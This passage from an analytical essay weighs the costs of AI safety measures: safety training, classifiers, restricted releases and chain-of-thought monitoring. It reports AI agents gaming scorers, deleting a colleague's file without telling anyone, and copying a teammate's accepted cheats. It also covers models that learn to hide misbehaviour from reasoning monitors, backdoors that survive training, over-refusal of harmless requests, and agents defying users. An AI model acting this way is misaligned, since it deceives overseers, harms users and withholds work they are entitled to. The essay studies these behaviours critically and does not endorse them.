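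Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. Training on SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one, DeepSeek32B, by one percentage point, or about two of the 198 questions used. It made the model only a little safer, reducing the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so little because SafeChain's text came from a closely related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote.

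The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The lost accuracy can't reflect a tradeoff with safety, because safety didn't improve. Training on unsuitable text can evidently harm a model by itself, and it may have caused some of the damage in the other experiments too.

Their tables don't give margins of error, which is normal in this field. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point loss in the table is a difference of three problems.

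Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an "unavoidable trade-off", at least when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards. But their safety training contained only harmful questions and refusals, so it omitted the kind of mixing that had worked for InstructGPT. SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests. It is also unclear which kind of refusal harms performance least. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, refusals with short trains of thought did the most damage, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better compromise.

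In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on harmful requests together with problems in maths, coding and other subjects. On harmful requests, a model earned rewards for assessing the danger in its reasoning, writing nothing harmful, giving an answer that agreed with its assessment, and adding useful advice to a refusal. They also used a projection method to remove the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning. They report better safety and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

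Their definition of the tax counts only losses:

tax = the larger of zero and (reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

A tax measured this way can never be negative, so random error can produce an apparent tax where none exists. If safety training had no effect, but each measured score was equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low, the average measured tax would be one point.

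A measured tax of zero can also mask a loss from safety training, because the extra maths practice should have raised the model's scores. Sun and colleagues compare each training step with a step of reasoning practice alone when deriving their method, but they define the overall tax by comparing the finished model with the starting model. Even a real gain in both safety and reasoning wouldn't prove that the new model had reached the frontier.

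Comparisons between finished models can give the opposite result from experiments on a single model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models by how well they resist attacks, and presents the fact that the three safest are all reasoning models as evidence that reasoning makes safety training more robust. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with s1.1-32B, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The findings are compatible because s1.1-32B had no further safety training after it learned to reason, whereas finished models normally have whatever safety training their developers chose.

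### Safety from the start

Safety training seems to reduce measured performance less when it comes before a model is trained as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The experimenters then gave the models a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

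The model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On questions from sources the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. The gap remained after later training as an assistant, with rates of 34% and 9% when a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Average performance fell by at most four percentage points across seven common capability tests. The comparison is better than most because the experimenters trained both models from scratch on the same general text. But each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so repeating the training often enough to separate a small loss from chance would be expensive. A four-point average loss could also include a larger loss on one of the seven tests. In addition, a choice between two written options is a limited measure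 of how an AI would act.

Adding the documents only in the last 10% of the base model's training preserved most of the benefit. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model and measure the loss in performance before committing to it.

### Agents that act too soon

An AI agent can do damage while carrying out a legitimate request, so safety involves more than refusing harmful ones. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied tasks that carry this risk, such as freeing space on a full disk without deleting important files. The tasks come from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tests in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness.

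Plaut ran 27 language models as agents on every task and paired better and worse attempts at the same task from the resulting 3,888 records. Plaut used these pairs to train four open models, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better attempt in each pair. Some training runs used pairs chosen for safety, some used pairs chosen for helpfulness, and some used one kind and then the other. Others used pairs in which one attempt scored much higher on the average of safety and helpfulness. A model that had not scored the training data judged the results on tasks that the trained models had not seen.

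The open models usually acted at the first opportunity, without checking what the user needed. Safety training greatly reduced this behavior, and 84% of the improvement remained after later training for helpfulness. But the models trained first for safety were still less helpful than those trained only for helpfulness. Across all the kinds of training, safer models tended to be less helpful, with a linear fit giving an R² of 0.77. Training for both at once gave a result on the same line.

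This line isn't a Pareto frontier. In the records Plaut used for training, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some of the models that produced the records scored highly on both. An agent that uses its tools to gather information, then offers the user clear options and waits for a decision, usually gets full marks for safety and high marks for helpfulness.

The tasks didn't make the loss unavoidable. The models failed to learn behaviour that was present in their own training examples. Plaut tested only standard DPO and notes that methods designed for several goals might do better. Model size may also matter, since GPT-5 mini did well on both measures and the four trained models are fairly small.

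### When the test changes the answer

Developers also have to keep a model safe while they adapt it to a new task, and the measured result can depend on the choice of test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including school maths and multiple-choice science. They trained each pairing of model and dataset under four settings, with five passes through the data. After each pass, they measured the model's accuracy on the new task, which had checkable answers, and its responses to 1,840 unsafe requests.

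Some models overfitted to the multiple-choice format and answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. The models' measured safety fell because they had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

The results also depended on when the models were tested. Responses generally became more harmful during the first two passes and less harmful later. For both models with eight billion parameters, harmfulness after five passes was about the same as before training. Testing after one pass instead of at the end of training could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether adapting these models makes them unsafe. Conclusions also changed with the set of unsafe requests, and with whether the judge looked for harmful content or for a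 failure to refuse.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the same tests on SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished update to keep it closer to the changes that alignment originally made to the model. Since SafeLoRA involves no training, they could compare the same model with and without it. It lowered accuracy in the Llama models but had different results in Qwen, so a loss measured in one family of models is weak evidence about another.

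### Does safety take more effort in larger models?

Most of these experiments used small models, so it matters how the cost changes with size. Canale proposes to measure this separately for each risk, as

burden = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model, and the burden is the effort needed to bring one kind of failure below a fixed limit. If α is below one, the burden grows more slowly than the model. If α is above one, safety takes a growing share of any budget that is proportional to size.

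Canale published the plans for two studies before carrying them out. One reanalysed public data on Pythia models trained to classify text even when an adversary had changed it. The other trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. The last column of the table applies each estimate of α to a hundredfold increase in model size.

| Failure to correct | Estimate of α | Computing needed by a model 100 times larger |
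|---|---|---|
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | −0.05 | 0.8 times as much |
| Choosing risky behaviour when asked (Qwen2.5) | 0.48 | 9 times as much |
| Succumbing to attacks (Pythia) | 0.60 | 16 times as much |
| Telling users what they want to hear (Qwen2.5) | 0.89 | 60 times as much |

Canale treats the last estimate as undetermined because the data don't establish whether α is below one. For the other three, safety's share of the budget fell as the models grew.

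There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to much larger models. First, in the Qwen study, the burden grew faster among the larger models, with α approaching one at the top of the range. Second, Canale proves that if the total burden is the sum of several such formulas with different exponents, estimates from small models will be too low for large ones. For example, if the burden is 10 × N^0.5 + 0.1 × N^1.2, it grows as if α were 0.52 between sizes 1 and 10, where the first term is much larger. Between sizes 1,000 and 10,000, the second term is larger, and the burden grows as if α were 1.01.

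The estimates also cover only failures that the developer knows about. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in the Qwen models. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but when it didn't, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes.

These figures measure training effort, which is part of Leike's development tax, rather than lost capability. Canale also lists lost capability at a fixed level of safety as a possible measure of burden, and this measure bears most directly on the performance tax. Canale found no earlier study that had directly measured any such burden across model sizes, and makes no claim about the most advanced models.

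### Capable models that seldom cheat

For those models, the best public evidence compares finished products. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each agent attempts every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

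OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the most capable models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network.

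These results refute the claim that a highly capable model must cheat often on tasks like Gray Swan's, but they don't show that OpenAI reduced cheating without giving up any capability. Nobody outside the company knows how well GPT-6.2 Astra would have performed if OpenAI had spent the same computing power and staff time on capability alone. Comparing it with other models doesn't tell us, because developers differ in money, data and skill as well as in how much they care about cheating. A company with more money, data and skill can build a model that is both more capable and more honest than its rivals' models, and still lose some capability through safety training. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer's methods may explain more of the ranking than capability does.

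The two tests also measured different things under different conditions. The AI Security Institute switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so its result doesn't describe the product customers use. And a low rate of cheating in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute had tested on hacking tasks by July cheated. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in experiments that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

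Cheating can also distort the capability scores that researchers use to calculate the tax. Suppose an agent solves 70 out of 100 programming problems and cheats on another 20, and an automatic check accepts all 90. Safety training stops the cheating, and the agent then solves five of those 20 problems. Its score falls from 90 to 75, a tax of 15 points, even though the number of problems it solves rises from 70 to 75.

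## What safeguards cost once a model is in use

Developers can also make a system safer without changing the model's weights. They can check requests and answers with a second AI system, send some requests to a weaker model, or restrict who may use the model. The drawbacks of these safeguards are easier to isolate than those of safety training, because a developer can run the same model with and without them.

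### Classifiers that check requests and answers

A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system, usually much smaller than the model it guards. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Either can stop the answer. Anthropic calls its classifiers constitutional because their training data come from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to block and allow.

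The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the extra computing and refusals limited its practical use.

Their replacement works in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange by measuring how far the model's internal representations point in a "harmful" direction. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated those representations. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a small language model that scores the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Like the proposal for a concentrated safety tax, this reserves the more compute-intensive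 check for the few cases that might need it.

The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Paid testers tried to break each one.

| Design | Computing power (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
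| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The figures in the second column are relative to the other safeguards, not to the cost of running the model. If the first design still added 23% to that cost, the last would add about 0.8%.

The new design explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to. Anthropic's more recent version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design, but if the two were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The saving in computing power is much more certain than either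 of these improvements.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Attacks are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous and that a classifier scores each request. Scores for harmless and dangerous requests are each normally distributed, but dangerous requests score four standard deviations higher on average. A better classifier widens the gap to five. With either classifier, the operator can choose a lenient cut-off, which catches 90% of dangerous requests, or a strict one, which catches 99%.

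| Classifier and cut-off | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, lenient | 90 | 10 | 3,280 |
| Older, strict | 99 | 1 | 47,100 |
| Better, lenient | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Better, strict | 99 | 1 | 3,750 |

With the older classifier and the lenient cut-off, 97% of the blocked requests are harmless. If only ten requests in a million were dangerous, the classifier would block just as many harmless requests but only nine dangerous ones instead of 90.

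Changing a classifier's cut-off trades missed attacks against false alarms along a frontier. With the older classifier, catching the last nine attacks means blocking almost 44,000 more harmless requests. A better classifier shifts the whole frontier. At its strict setting, it misses a tenth as many attacks as the older one at its lenient setting, with about the same number of false alarms.

### From restricted access to a weaker substitute

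In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. The company wanted stronger safeguards before letting the public use a model so good at hacking. Everybody else went without the model, even for work that had nothing to do with hacking.

On June 9, the company launched two versions of a newer model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went to the selected organisations. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead if Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

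A rate per session isn't comparable with a rate per request. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of requests at random, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag. Some users' experience also differs greatly from the average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist got little benefit from using Fable 5 at work.

How much a user lost also depended on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The scores were much closer when the task was to reproduce a known flaw from a description, with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8.

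The benefit was just as concentrated. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Across all kinds of harmful requests, Fable 5 responded safely 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier AI models, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. At first Fable 5 did this without telling the user. After criticism, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026). The share of traffic understates the harm of a hidden restriction, because users who get a poor answer can't tell whether to try another model.

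Anthropic required all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, which meant some loss of privacy for people who had done nothing suspicious. It also took staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

### How the cost changed after launch

On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

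By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so programmers faced more interruptions for very little extra safety. Redwood Research expected tradeoffs like this when the pressure on a developer comes from outside.

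The biology restrictions, by contrast, became less strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a larger performance tax to reduce the time-to-deployment tax. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

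The next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, provide an unusually clean measurement of a performance tax because they are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The 5.1-point gap excludes any effect of safety training, which was the same for both versions, and some of it could be chance. For customers without special access, Fable 5.1 was still an improvement over their best alternative from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

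Anthropic also expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than before, partly because it now let Fable search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. That part of the reduction came from a looser rule, so it isn't evidence that the classifiers had become more accurate. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that versions 5.2 of the two models, released by November, still differ only in their safeguards.

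### Refusals by the model itself

A model can also refuse a harmless request on its own, without any classifier. The June system card describes Mythos 5's rate of such refusals as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Mythos 5.1 lacks some of Fable's restrictions, so a biologist or security researcher using Fable 5.1 would meet more obstacles than that result suggests.

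A model can also easily achieve a low rate of over-refusal by refusing fewer requests of every kind. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 5 on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, where it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A customer could not tell from either result alone whether the newer model was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

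### Comparing these losses with the theorems

The remaining restrictions on biology fall where two of the theorems suggest they would. Mattsson and colleagues' theorem on public advice concerns an AI that can't tell who is asking, and in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, most of the loss falls on honest people whose questions resemble an attacker's. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so they need some of the same help as someone making a weapon.

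Special access for vetted scientists avoids the problem because vetting provides the missing information about the user. The suspension in June is an extreme example of what happens without that information. The company had to treat every user as a foreign national because it couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals.

Neither theorem explains why Fable 5 refused to interpret somebody's blood test. A toxicologist may ask exactly what a poisoner would, but someone asking about cholesterol doesn't, and Anthropic removed most such false alarms in two months. The theorems also give no minimum for the computing power a classifier needs, which fell by more than 95% between the first and last designs in the table. The proven limits on filters mean that no filter that uses little computing power can be guaranteed to stop every attack, but they don't determine how many honest users a filter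 must block to stop most attacks.

### The cost of keeping reasoning informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second AI system to read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires the model to write down any reasoning that a harmful action takes, in a form the second system can understand.

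*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical condition. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the model's action. Monitoring the reasoning can help only if

I(Z; O | X) > 0

which means that the reasoning reveals something about the action that the prompt doesn't. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at some task. If it mentions cheating whenever it cheats, a monitor can be right every time. If it writes the same text whether it cheats or not, even a perfect monitor can only guess. The condition limits what a monitor can learn, but it doesn't prove that informative reasoning makes a model less capable.

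Researchers at OpenAI have used the term "monitorability tax" for two practical drawbacks. Baker and colleagues introduced it for the first in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning could at first make it more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model kept misbehaving but stopped revealing its intentions. They suggested that developers may have to forgo strong penalties of this kind, in which case the tax is the early improvement they lose.

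Safeguards can also require more computing power. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The small model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power overall. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens at four units of computing each, and the small one writes 6,000 tokens at one unit each. Using the small model raises the total from 4,000 units to 6,000, which is a 50% tax by Leike's measure.

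A made-up example shows how a penalty on written reasoning can mislead a developer. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and discusses 90 of them in its reasoning. After training with the penalty, it takes 80 and discusses 40. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had fallen by a fifth. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would now miss half of the shortcuts, up from a tenth.

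Like the flawed training score in the example with five policies, such a penalty rewards the wrong thing, because the model can reduce it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. A penalty based on the model's actions wouldn't have this fault, but the developer would need another way to detect the shortcuts.

### Could guardrails against misuse cause misalignment?

Readable reasoning helps developers notice when a model acts against their wishes. Refusals and classifiers mainly protect against users who want to do harm. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that protecting against harmful users can make the model itself behave worse.

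simeon_c argues that a model has to become extremely suspicious to resist skilled and persistent attempts to get forbidden help, and that this suspicion spreads to harmless situations that resemble the forbidden ones. The model may then defy its user or take drastic action. The main evidence is an incident in which AI agents defied simeon_c's co-founder. simeon_c also points out that recent incidents of misbehaviour have clustered around cybersecurity, where guardrails are especially strict. Anthropic's September system card gives this some support. In it, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

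However, a cluster of incidents isn't enough to identify the cause. Agents in cybersecurity tests have hacking tools and instructions to break into things, and researchers watch them closely, so we would expect more reported incidents there even if guardrails had no effect. A single incident isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and simeon_c acknowledges that experiments are needed.

simeon_c nevertheless favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards, and would consider the case clear if more than half of critical attacks already used the leading companies' models. But that figure would leave out the attacks that the safeguards had prevented. If there were 60 serious attacks using those models and 40 others, the safeguards might have stopped none or several hundred.

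One proposed experiment would give a model tasks ranging from close to hacking to unrelated to it, and measure misbehaviour in each. simeon_c predicts that misbehaviour would rise steeply as the tasks get close to hacking. Giving the same tasks to models with different guardrails would make the result more informative. Fable and Mythos would be a good pair for testing classifiers, which simeon_c suspects may be enough to cause the problem. Because the two share the same weights, testing the effect of trained refusals would require another model, trained the same way but without refusals.
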